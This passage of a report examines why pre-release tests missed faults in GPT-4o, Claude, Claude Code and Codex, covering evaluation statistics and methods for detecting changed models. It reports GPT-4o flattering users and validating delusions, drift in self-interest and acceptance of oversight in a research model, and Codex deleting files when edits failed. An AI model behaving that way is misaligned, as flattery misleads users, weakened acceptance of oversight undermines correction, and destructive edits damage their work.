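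If xAI's accounts are right, an employee deliberately wrote a new instruction in May, and a software update accidentally restored old ones in July. Stricter control over who may edit the prompt could prevent a repeat of May but would not have stopped the July update, which didn't involve editing the prompt. After the May incident, xAI published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Someone reading them in July would probably not have found the old instructions, because a separate piece of code added those.

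## Why tests before release did not stop these updates

OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o in four ways before launching it, and most of the results were good. Anthropic spent several weeks testing the length limit that later made Claude Code worse at coding, and found nothing wrong. Both companies use several kinds of test because each kind detects only some faults.

### What each kind of test can detect

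An offline evaluation scores a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks, without involving real users. OpenAI has sets for math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Such tests are good at detecting the loss of a skill they measure. But a model can become sycophantic and still solve every math problem, because solving one gives it no occasion to flatter the user. Neutrally worded questions may also fail to reveal the fault. An expert told Fortune (2025) that a sycophantic model may answer the same question differently depending on how the user phrases it.

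Anthropic's evaluations in the summer of 2025 "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting," according to its postmortem (quoted in Willison, 2025). One reason was that Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. If Claude writes a Thai word in the middle of a calculation but still reaches the right total, it passes a test that checks only the total, though a user who sees the word may well complain.

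OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a launch, but in April 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on topics like suicide and health. Praising a user's bad business plan falls into neither category. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track overall progress than to block launches. It reserves red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new products. The company expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", so it presumably did not red-team it.

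In hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks," staff who know its Model Spec well talk with the new model and judge whether it feels helpful and respectful. They can notice faults that nobody has written a test for. But each tester has time for only a limited number of conversations, and managers may find it hard to weigh testers' impressions against a measured gain.

Once a model has passed its safety checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users to see how real people react. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures don't show whether users come back for good advice or for praise.

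A/B test results are also averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. At that rate, a test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. Even if a new version harmed all of them, their clicks would hardly change the average, and some of them might give its responses a thumbs-up.

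Software changes also go through code review, in which colleagues or an AI model read the altered lines, and through automated tests. A unit test checks one piece of code by itself, while an end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. These methods are good at finding logic errors but less useful for a system prompt, because nobody can tell from reading an English instruction how it will affect a model's coding. Reading Anthropic's token-selection code also would not have shown that the compiler was translating it wrongly.

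Software companies also have their staff use the product for everyday work, a practice known as dogfooding. Staff work in long, untidy sessions, so they can run into faults that short test tasks never trigger. But they often use a different version from the public, with experimental features switched on, so they can miss faults in the public version.

### The decision to launch HH

OpenAI narrowed its many candidates for the April 2025 update to the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some of its users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

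Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track usage by the hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected, because OpenAI had until then judged its work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, when Turley oversaw the update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

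HH also had to pass a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not yet turned their work into launch tests. The people making the decision therefore had to weigh good offline scores, including on tests of behavior, and a favorable A/B test against the unease of some expert testers. OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." It launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it. Altman announced that the update had improved both intelligence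 and personality.

A week later, OpenAI wrote that this had been "the wrong call." Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Georgetown Law saw the lack of a sycophancy test as one sign that OpenAI had released the update too early, despite publicly promising "rigorous measurement."

The testers' opinion of HH deserved more weight than it got, though this is easier to say in hindsight. Testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI has not published how often their misgivings proved right. But the company could have known in April that its A/B test was weak evidence, because the test counted thumbs-up clicks and the training had rewarded the model for answers that earned them. HH would probably have done well on that measure whether or not its advice had improved, whereas the testers were judging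 it by a different standard.

### What the testers had warned about

The two main accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. Citing three employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

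Both statements could be literally true, perhaps because nobody wrote the word "sycophancy" in the formal test results. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while," and the Slack channel may have been part of that discussion. The Times does not report who read the channel, or whether the people who approved the launch did.

Whether another test would have helped depends on which account is closer to the truth. If the testers had only a vague feeling, a sycophancy evaluation could have turned it into a finding that managers would take seriously. But if they had already named the fault, OpenAI gave that finding less weight than the user ratings, and might have done the same with the result of another test.

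The Times's description of the warning supports the second reading, since praising users in over-the-top language is sycophancy even if the testers didn't call it that. But the employees were speaking months later, when everyone knew what had been wrong with HH. OpenAI gave its account within days, but it had a reputation to protect. Internal messages from April 2025 would be better evidence than either account. Some may become public, because Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12, 2026, for records on sycophancy, among other subjects.

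### What the Claude Code changes passed

Of the three Claude Code changes in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's tests detected the harm from only one, the lower default reasoning effort. Anthropic had relevant evidence before it launched that change and later decided that it had weighed the evidence wrongly, as OpenAI did with HH.

The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning is a clearer case of a fault that tests missed. Anthropic wrote that the bug got past several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by its own staff. To trigger it, a tester had to leave a session idle for more than an hour, or simulate that delay, and then send at least two messages. The harness was supposed to delete old reasoning on the first message after a break, so a test that stopped there would have found nothing wrong.

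Some of Anthropic's staff presumably left sessions idle too, but they were using different builds of Claude Code from the public's. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One, run only inside the company, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, staff did not see the bug even when they tested public builds. Anthropic did not say how many customers' sessions the display change had suppressed the bug in.

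A good enough reviewer could have found the bug by reading the code. During its investigation, Anthropic reran its AI code reviewer on the faulty changes, this time with access to the other code repositories they depended on. Opus 4.7, which was released three weeks after the bug, found it, but Opus 4.6 did not, apparently even with the extra code. The extra code was useful because the fault lay in how Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning worked together. The trial covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and the company did not report how often the same reviewer raises false alarms over harmless code.

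Anthropic put the limit of 25 words between tool calls through "multiple weeks of internal testing," and none of its evaluations showed a decline. The 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 appeared only after the release, on one evaluation in a broader set. A drop on one evaluation among many could be chance, but that is less likely when two models drop on the same one.

Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks in either set of evaluations. The original set may have had no tasks that the limit made harder, or too few for a 3% drop to stand out.

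### How many tasks it takes to detect a small drop

A model that passes 70% of its tasks today may pass 69% or 72% tomorrow without having changed, because its answers are partly random and a different set of tasks may be slightly easier or harder. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, shows how to use methods that are routine in other sciences to calculate whether an evaluation is large enough to distinguish a real difference from this noise.

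Suppose an engineer gives the old version of a model one set of tasks and the new version another set of the same size. Each task is either a pass or a fail, and the model tries each one once. The number of tasks needed for each version is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the usual pass rate and *d* is the size of the drop. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the engineer has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the engineer has an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of size *d*.

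With a pass rate of 70%, the formula reduces to about 3.3 / *d*². Detecting a drop of three percentage points therefore takes 3.3 / 0.03², or about 3,700 tasks per version. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, has 500. With 500 tasks per version, the engineer would detect the drop only about 18% of the time. If Anthropic's 3% meant 3% of the score, from 70% to 67.9%, the engineer would need about 7,500 tasks per version. Similarly, according to the description of *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, a two-point gap between models on a benchmark of a few thousand tasks is often no larger than the noise.

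Faults that affect only some requests are much harder to detect, because the unaffected requests dilute the drop in the average pass rate. In the worst hour of the Claude routing fault, 16% of requests went to the wrong server. If misrouting made a request 10 percentage points less likely to pass, the average pass rate would have fallen by 1.6 points in that hour, and by only 0.08 points at the initial share of 0.8%. The 10 points are an assumption, because Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were.

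| Share of requests affected | Loss on affected requests | Drop in the average | Tasks per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 10 points | 330 |
| 100% | 3 points | 3 points | 3,700 |
| 16% | 10 points | 1.6 points | 13,000 |
| 0.8% | 10 points | 0.08 points | 5 million |

The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so a fault that affects one-twentieth as many requests takes 400 times as many tasks to detect. Even running the 13,000 tasks would have been difficult, because the share was at 16% for only an hour and the engineer would have had to run them all on the new version in that time.

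These figures assume that test requests go to the wrong server as often as users' requests do, and that the results of different tasks are independent. Sticky routing, which keeps each session on one server, would violate the second assumption. If a test program ran its tasks in 100 sessions, there would be a 45% chance at the 0.8% rate that none of them reached a faulty server. Related questions also violate it. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct margin of error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Offsetting that takes about nine times as many questions.

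Engineers can use fewer tasks if they give both versions the same ones and compare the results task by task. This cancels out much of the variation that arises because some tasks are harder than others for every version. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of tasks needed, to about 1,800 for the three-point drop, 6,400 for the fault affecting 16% of requests and 2.6 million for the one affecting 0.8%. In Miller's own example, which also assumes that the model's answers add no randomness to the scores, 969 tasks are enough to detect a three-point difference.

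Most tests of a chatbot or coding agent do have this randomness, and pairing does not remove it. Engineers can reduce it by having the model answer each task several times and averaging the scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that random answers usually add more noise than the choice of tasks does. In one example, two models that each pass about half of the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval normally have to differ by 11 points before the difference is significant. Either pairing or averaging lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

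The gain from averaging can be larger when the two versions are closely related, as they are before and after an update. In Wang's comparison of models trained from the same starting point, averaging 36 answers to each SWE-bench task would make a difference about a quarter as large detectable, but it would take 18,000 answers per version. Averaging avoids the need to write more tasks, but it does not reduce the computing needed, and detecting a drop of 0.08 points would still take millions of answers.

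In early August 2025, nobody at Anthropic had a reason to single out the long-context servers. An engineer who already suspected them could have found the fault with far fewer tasks. If every test request goes to a faulty server, the score falls by the full 10 points, and 330 tasks per version are enough to detect that.

### Four reasons for a miss

A test can miss a fault because it does not measure the quality that got worse, because it scores the fault as an improvement, because its sample is too small, or because it runs on a different system from the one people use. Several of these reasons can apply to the same update.

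| Fault | Test | Why the test missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Offline evaluations | Did not measure sycophancy |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | A/B test | Measured approval, which flattery raises |
| Claude requests on the wrong servers | Regular evaluations | Did not run continuously on the live service, and would have needed a huge sample |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | Staff use | Staff had different builds and experiments |
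| Length limit in Claude Code | Original set of evaluations | Lacked the right tasks or had too few |

A remedy that addresses one of these reasons may do nothing about another. If OpenAI had repeated its A/B test on ten times as many users, it would only have become more certain that people liked HH. Anthropic could have run millions of tasks on correctly configured servers in August 2025 without sending any through the faulty router. Anthropic drew the same conclusion and afterward moved its quality checks onto the live service.

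Tests also missed the compiler bug that dropped Claude's most likely token, partly because of where the tests ran. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes, so a test at a fixed size could have passed every time while some users were getting bad answers.

Even a test that measures the right quality can miss a decline if it reports only an average. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built a set of questions to detect changes in a model's conduct after further training. In a preliminary run, the overall score for seven traits did not change, although the model had shifted on two of them, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. For example, if a model gets 14 points worse on one trait in seven and stays the same on the rest, its overall score falls by only two points.

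Kaplan also found that a model can pass a test at one setting and fail it at another. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful material. When the copies reasoned first, even one trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, copies behaved worse the more harmful advice they had been trained on.

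Kaplan made these changes deliberately and only in small models, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in Claude or ChatGPT. But providers change how much their models reason, as Anthropic did in March 2026. Results from tests run at high reasoning effort may therefore not hold for users whose default is medium.

### Whether more evaluations would have been enough

Anthropic's length limit is the best evidence that more evaluations would have solved the problem. The broader set of evaluations revealed the harm within four days of the release, so Anthropic could probably have found it during the weeks of testing before release. OpenAI had even less excuse for not having a test for sycophancy. Its own Model Spec already discouraged the behavior, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

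A sycophancy test would not have needed many prompts if HH was as blatantly sycophantic as the screenshots suggest. For example, if the previous version flattered the user on 10% of test prompts and HH did so on 30% (both rates are invented), about 60 prompts per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, agreed that the company should have had tests for sycophancy, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* he also asked what they would have shown. Sycophancy is hard to test for partly because it takes several forms. Syco-bench, a public benchmark, has four tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, adopts the user's position, prefers an idea because it is the user's, or plays along with delusions. A model's result on one test is generally a poor guide to its results on the others, perhaps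 because the forms are largely independent or because some of the tests measure something else. Either way, a company that used only one of these tests could approve a model that does badly on another.

The company also has to choose what to compare the new model with. OpenAI would naturally have compared HH with GG, the March version already in service, which was itself too flattering. That comparison shows only how much worse HH was than GG. If each update is slightly more sycophantic than the last, they may all pass even though the total change can be large. A fixed limit on flattery avoids this, but someone has to decide where to set it.

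Most developers use another AI model to score the answers in these tests, and a judge that favors agreeable answers could miss sycophancy. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases mostly cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. Shapira and colleagues found that publicly available reward models often score agreement above correction, so an increase in sycophancy could be such a change.

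Even a bad sycophancy score might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI already had evaluations for hallucination and deception but mostly did not use them to block releases, and it might have treated a sycophancy score the same way. Because the A/B results were so favorable, managers might have explained away a poor score, much as they discounted the testers' unease.

More evaluations also mean more false alarms. If a provider runs 20 independent evaluations on a model that has not changed, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Staff who see a warning with most updates will learn to ignore warnings. The provider can reduce the chance of any false alarm across all 20 to about 5% by requiring stronger evidence in each evaluation, but detecting a three-point drop then takes nearly 7,000 tasks per version in each evaluation instead of 3,700.

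Some faults would not have occurred to anyone testing the model. Before late 2025, nobody at OpenAI had a reason to write an evaluation that counted mentions of goblins. Hands-on testing is more useful for catching such surprises. For example, employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins.

For faults in the serving software, a direct test of the code may work better than an evaluation of the model's answers. InfoQ reported that the programmer Mike Hearn criticized Anthropic's 2025 postmortem for an apparent absence of unit tests and for plans that simply relied more heavily on evaluations. His evidence was that the code Anthropic published for the compiler bug only printed its results instead of checking them. That doesn't prove that Anthropic had no unit tests, but his point about method is good. A unit test could run approximate top-k and exact top-k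 on the same list of probabilities and report an error if the most likely token was missing from the approximate result. A single missing token would prove the fault, so engineers would not need to run thousands of evaluation tasks.

Such a test would still have had to reproduce the conditions that triggered the bug. Approximate top-k might have worked correctly by itself, so engineers would have had to test it inside the complete program, on the TPUs that served Claude, at many batch sizes.

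## How the faults were noticed and traced after release

Users noticed most of these faults before the providers did. They use the models for all kinds of work, including work that nobody thought to test, so their complaints can reveal almost any fault. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic wrote that evaluations and monitoring were important but that it also needed "continuous signal from users." But users also complain when nothing has changed, so engineers have to work out which complaints are about a real fault.

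### Telling a real decline from the usual complaints

In April 2026, Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, answered complaints about Claude Code on Hacker News. One user wrote that for years ChatGPT's models had started well and then got worse within weeks. Another replied that people had been saying this since GPT-4 without producing evidence, although their old conversations were still in their chat histories. The second user thought that people expect more of a model once the novelty wears off.

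The work can also get harder as a program grows. A coding assistant often seems brilliant on the first features and much less so once it has to fit changes into thousands of existing lines. One user who had seen such a decline tried to rule this out by returning to an early version of the project, and still got worse results than a month before. Another abandoned a feature, asked for it again about two weeks later, and got a far worse result. These comparisons are better evidence than a general impression, but each relied on only a few outputs, which vary at random.

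A small fault adds few complaints to the usual number. Suppose 100,000 people use a model and 500 of them complain in an ordinary week (the figures are invented). If a fault affects 0.8% of users and one in 20 of those complains, the total rises to 540. Chance alone would move the total up or down by about 20, and a new release or a popular post would move it much more, so nobody would take 540 as a warning. If the fault affects 16% of users, the total rises to 1,300, which is hard to miss.

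In early August 2025, when the routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, Anthropic similarly could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation. It began to investigate late that month, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The early complaints about Claude Code in 2026 also looked like normal variation. After the postmortem, Willison (2026) noted that the high volume of complaints had been "grounded in real problems."

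Some people affected by a fault don't complain because they blame themselves. Kris Kang, a product head at the software company JetBrains, told LeadDev (*How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis*, 2026) that developers who don't hear about a change have to guess whether the problem is their code, their prompt, the model or the tools around it. Others aren't watching the model's output. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with Claude sees a bad answer and corrects it, but in an automated system the mistake may not surface until three tasks later.

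The content of complaints can matter more than their number. An engineer can do little with "Claude has become lazy," which may only reflect a user's rising expectations, but a Thai word in an English answer is evidence of a fault by itself. Anthropic credited the discovery of the 2026 faults to people who had sent reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

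### Why the Claude bugs were hard to trace

In late August 2025, three bugs were affecting Claude at the same time, producing different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. One user might see Chinese characters, another might get poor answers for a whole session, and a third might notice nothing. The reports would have seemed contradictory to engineers who assumed a single cause. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like random, inconsistent degradation.

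Anthropic's evaluations did not confirm users' reports that something was wrong, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations people were complaining about, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Willison quotes the company's explanation that these controls protect users but keep engineers from examining the exchanges they need to reproduce a bug. Complaints on social media rarely include the whole conversation, so engineers may learn that something went wrong but have nothing to test.

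Complaints rose sharply on August 29. Anthropic had changed its load balancing that day, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Its staff knew that complaints were increasing online, but they had no clear way to relate them to recent changes and did not immediately make the connection. A chart of complaints per hour with every release marked on it might have helped, although that week's chart would have shown releases on August 25, 26 and 29, all of which had caused or worsened a fault.

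Anthropic found the bug with the most conspicuous symptom, foreign characters in English answers, eight days after introducing it. Correcting the routing rules took 30 days. On September 9, Anthropic announced that it had resolved two bugs but was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added that the second bug had also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic introduced the Claude Code faults of 2026 one after another. It started investigating in early March, around the time it lowered the default reasoning effort. On March 26, while that investigation was under way, it released the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. Its staff could not reproduce the bug at first because of two unrelated experiments, and they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

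By then they already had a plausible explanation for the complaints, which may have made a second cause harder to see. In early April, Cherny attributed the reported decline mainly to changes in how much Claude reasoned by default. When a user said Claude was rushing its work even at high effort, Cherny asked for a report through the `/bug` command so that his team could check whether there was a fault or the result was "within variance." Another user sent five transcripts, which led Cherny to suggest turning off adaptive thinking.

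One person replied to bcherny that turning it off made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts tried this and still got poor results. Anthropic did not fix the deletion bug until April 10, so that bug may have caused some of the failures that continued under the new setting.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI had faced similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in the autumn of 2025. The complaints increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15. The Codex team saw no immediate evidence of a decline, either in their own use of Codex or in their main product metrics, but they assigned some of their best engineers to investigate full-time and published the results on October 31.

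The day after announcing the investigation, the team released a better feedback command. Users could mark a result as good, bad or a bug and describe what had happened. Engineers could then trace that conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had produced the answers. If one group of servers gets twice as many complaints per session as the rest, engineers can start investigating it before they know what is wrong. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

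OpenAI also tried to reduce the number of things that could be wrong. Everyone at the company switched to the same setup as its customers, and the team removed more than 60 feature flags and began removing 80 more. A feature flag is a switch that lets a company turn on a piece of code for only some users. Sixty flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, so two customers with the same version of Codex may be running combinations that nobody has tested.

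A bad answer may drive users away before they complain. The team therefore trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention to details of each request, including the Codex version, operating system, time of day, subscription plan, and the hardware and server group that handled it. Such models can mislead if, for example, older chips handle most late-evening requests, because the chips will seem to drive away users who are leaving to go to bed. For this reason, OpenAI also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, and the retention analysis gave this some support, so the company took them out of service.

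The team found a bug in constrained sampling, a method that restricts which tokens a model can choose so that its output has a required form. The bug led to sequences of tokens that were unusual for the model, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In the published example, an English explanation of some code ends in Korean. OpenAI believed that this had affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

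OpenAI also found that a growing share of Codex sessions used compaction. When a conversation nearly fills the space a model can read, Codex has the model summarize it, clears the text and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that the model did worse the more often this happened in one session, so users could be right that Codex was getting worse for them even if OpenAI had not introduced a new bug. The team changed the software to stop it from summarizing earlier summaries, and added a warning advising people to keep conversations short.

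User reports also revealed two problems with the model's behavior. When it failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote a new one, which could leave the file missing or incomplete if something interrupted the process. It also retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits.

Much of the work was ruling out possible causes. Engineers reviewed more than 100 past changes to the API that Codex uses and compared the exact tokens sent to the model over several months. They found two extra line breaks and concluded that they were harmless. Evaluations of every Codex version from 0.40 onward, the web search feature and two months of prompt changes showed no decline.

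OpenAI attributed the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and changes in behavior over time, rather than to a single large fault. This is plausible, but the company did not estimate how many bad sessions came from compaction or the older hardware, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the decline its findings explain.

### A fault the investigation missed

In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user, johnzfitch, reports finding at least one more fault in Codex that October. When Codex runs a program on someone's computer, the program should inherit that person's environment variables, settings that include where to find shared libraries of code. Starting with version 0.43.0, released on October 1, 2025, a security measure deleted some of these variables without warning before Codex had fully started.

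Most people would not have noticed the fault, but some scientific and graphics-chip software depends on those variables. A program that could not find its fast math library used a slow one instead. In johnzfitch's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. Programs that fell back from the graphics chip to the ordinary processor could run 100 to 300 times slower.

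The finder has an interest in making the discovery sound important. But the account links to a public bug report of January 8, 2026, and a fix that OpenAI accepted the next day, and it quotes release notes in which the company thanks johnzfitch. These records are good evidence that the fault existed and went uncorrected for 100 days, but much weaker evidence that it explains the complaints OpenAI had investigated. The complaints had started two weeks before the faulty version came out, and the fault slowed down programs on certain computers without changing the model or its instructions.

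OpenAI evaluated versions from before and after the faulty release, but the evaluations could have detected the problem only on computers that needed the deleted variables. The company also checked for delays on its own servers, where slow programs on customers' machines would not show up. It attributed the repeated attempts with longer time limits to the model's persistence, but in some of those sessions the programs may have been running slowly.

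### The audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

On April 2, 2026, AMD director Stella Laurenzo filed a bug report calling Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks," according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Her report included an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

Press reports credit the analysis to Laurenzo, but its text is also on the GitHub page of the programmer Ben Vanik. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), Vanik explains that Claude wrote it from his data. The sessions therefore appear to be Vanik's, and so does the estimated March bill of $42,121 that *The Claude Code Nerf* attributed to Laurenzo.

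The main finding was that Claude had begun to change code without first reading it:

| Measure | January 30–February 12 | February 13–March 7 | March 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The audit also estimated how much Claude had been reasoning. From early March, Claude Code increasingly left the reasoning out of the saved files, but each block of reasoning still had a signature, a coded string attached to it. In 7,146 blocks that had both, longer reasoning almost always had a longer signature (a correlation of 0.971). The signatures suggested that the typical block had shrunk by 67% by late February, from about 2,200 characters to 720. The audit attributed the decline in quality to this loss of reasoning and noted that the decline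 had worsened as Claude Code hid more of the reasoning from users.

Cherny rejected the part about hidden reasoning. He wrote that the setting affected only what users saw, not how much Claude reasoned, and that Claude might have misread its own logs because they lacked the reasoning. He offered two other causes for the 67% fall: adaptive thinking, introduced on February 9, and the lower default effort in early March. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a fall in late February.

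A Hacker News user who identified himself as the report's author was not satisfied. He wrote that he had set effort to the maximum and turned adaptive thinking off, but Claude was still reasoning about a tenth as much as before. He believed Anthropic was limiting subscribers' reasoning according to how busy its servers were. Another user asked whether he had sent the same prompts through a subscription and through the API, which would have tested this directly, but the report's description of its methods does not mention such a comparison.

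The audit's data give little support to the idea that reasoning was limited according to demand. Claude's estimated reasoning in the later period was about 18% shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what many users suspected. The audit points to particular busy hours in the evening, but a comparison of 24 separate hours will usually turn up a few that fit the idea by chance. The estimate for 1 a.m., the hour with the longest reasoning, rests on 13 blocks.

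The comparison over time has problems too. Vanik ran one to three sessions at once in February but between five and ten or more in March, on more projects. File reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 the following week, within the period that the audit treats as good, so this measure evidently varies a lot with the task. A script that Vanik wrote to catch Claude stopping too early was triggered 173 times after March 8, but its count of zero before then means little because he wrote it in response to such incidents.

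Still, so many measures moved in the same direction that a real decline is likely, and the postmortem three weeks later confirmed that Claude Code had got worse. InfoQ judged that the symptoms in the audit "align closely" with the three causes Anthropic identified, though the postmortem did not verify every claim. The dates match less closely, because the audit's data end on April 1. The lower default effort applied for most of March and the deletion bug for only the last week of the month. The limit on the length of Claude's answers came two weeks after the data end.

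The postmortem also does not explain why Claude started reading less in mid-February, before the first change it lists. Adaptive thinking fits the timing, but Anthropic did not name it as a fault. If the audit is right about February, the company overstated its account when it told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the technical causes "in full."

### How outsiders can detect a changed model

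Vanik could examine only the sessions he happened to have saved. An outsider can get cleaner evidence by sending a model the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the answers.

In a well-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) ran several benchmarks on different versions of ChatGPT and reported large differences. Critics objected that they had mistaken changed behavior for lost ability. For example, if a model starts putting formatting marks around its code, a test that runs the whole answer as a program will fail, although the code may be as good as before. The change matters to a company whose software needs bare code, but it does not show that the model has become worse at programming.

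Benchmarks are also expensive to repeat. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a project called DailyBench that tested five models four times a day. The project cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

Another approach is to test whether a model's answers still come from the same distribution, regardless of whether they are right. In model equality testing, the tester collects many answers to 25 prompts, then does the same later. Two answers to one prompt usually differ even if nothing has changed. But if answers from different months differ more than answers from the same month do, the model or something around it has probably changed.

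Token probabilities provide more information per request. Suppose a model's first word is "Yes" with a probability of 60% in March and 55% in April. Someone who sees only the words would need well over a thousand answers from each month to detect this reliably. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, so the tester can see the difference almost directly. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x," ask for one token in reply, and repeat this to average out the small fluctuations that occur even in an unchanged model. They then calculate:

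*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|) / *n*

Here *a*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in the first set of replies, *b*ᵢ is the average in the second set, and *n* is the number of tokens seen. To decide whether *S* is unusually large, they pool all the replies, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and recalculate *S* each time. If random splits almost never give a value as large as the original, the two sets probably came from different models.

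The researchers compared the methods on 290 altered copies of five small open models. Some copies had only one extra step of training. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
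| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The margins of error for the algebra questions and the token probabilities overlap, so the main advantage of using token probabilities is their lower cost. This let the team check 189 real services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. None were in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked.

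These remain suspicions. The team asked some of the providers about changes it had detected by July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter returned token probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the tokens it returns. The researchers set the temperature to its minimum and look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. Tiny rounding differences then decide which one the user gets, so the answer varies when the same prompt is repeated. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which the model returns the same token every time.

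If a prompt has produced "A" and "B" equally often and the model is unchanged, three new requests will still all produce the same reply 25% of the time. The team therefore uses five such prompts, because the chance that each of the five gives three identical replies is only about 0.1%.

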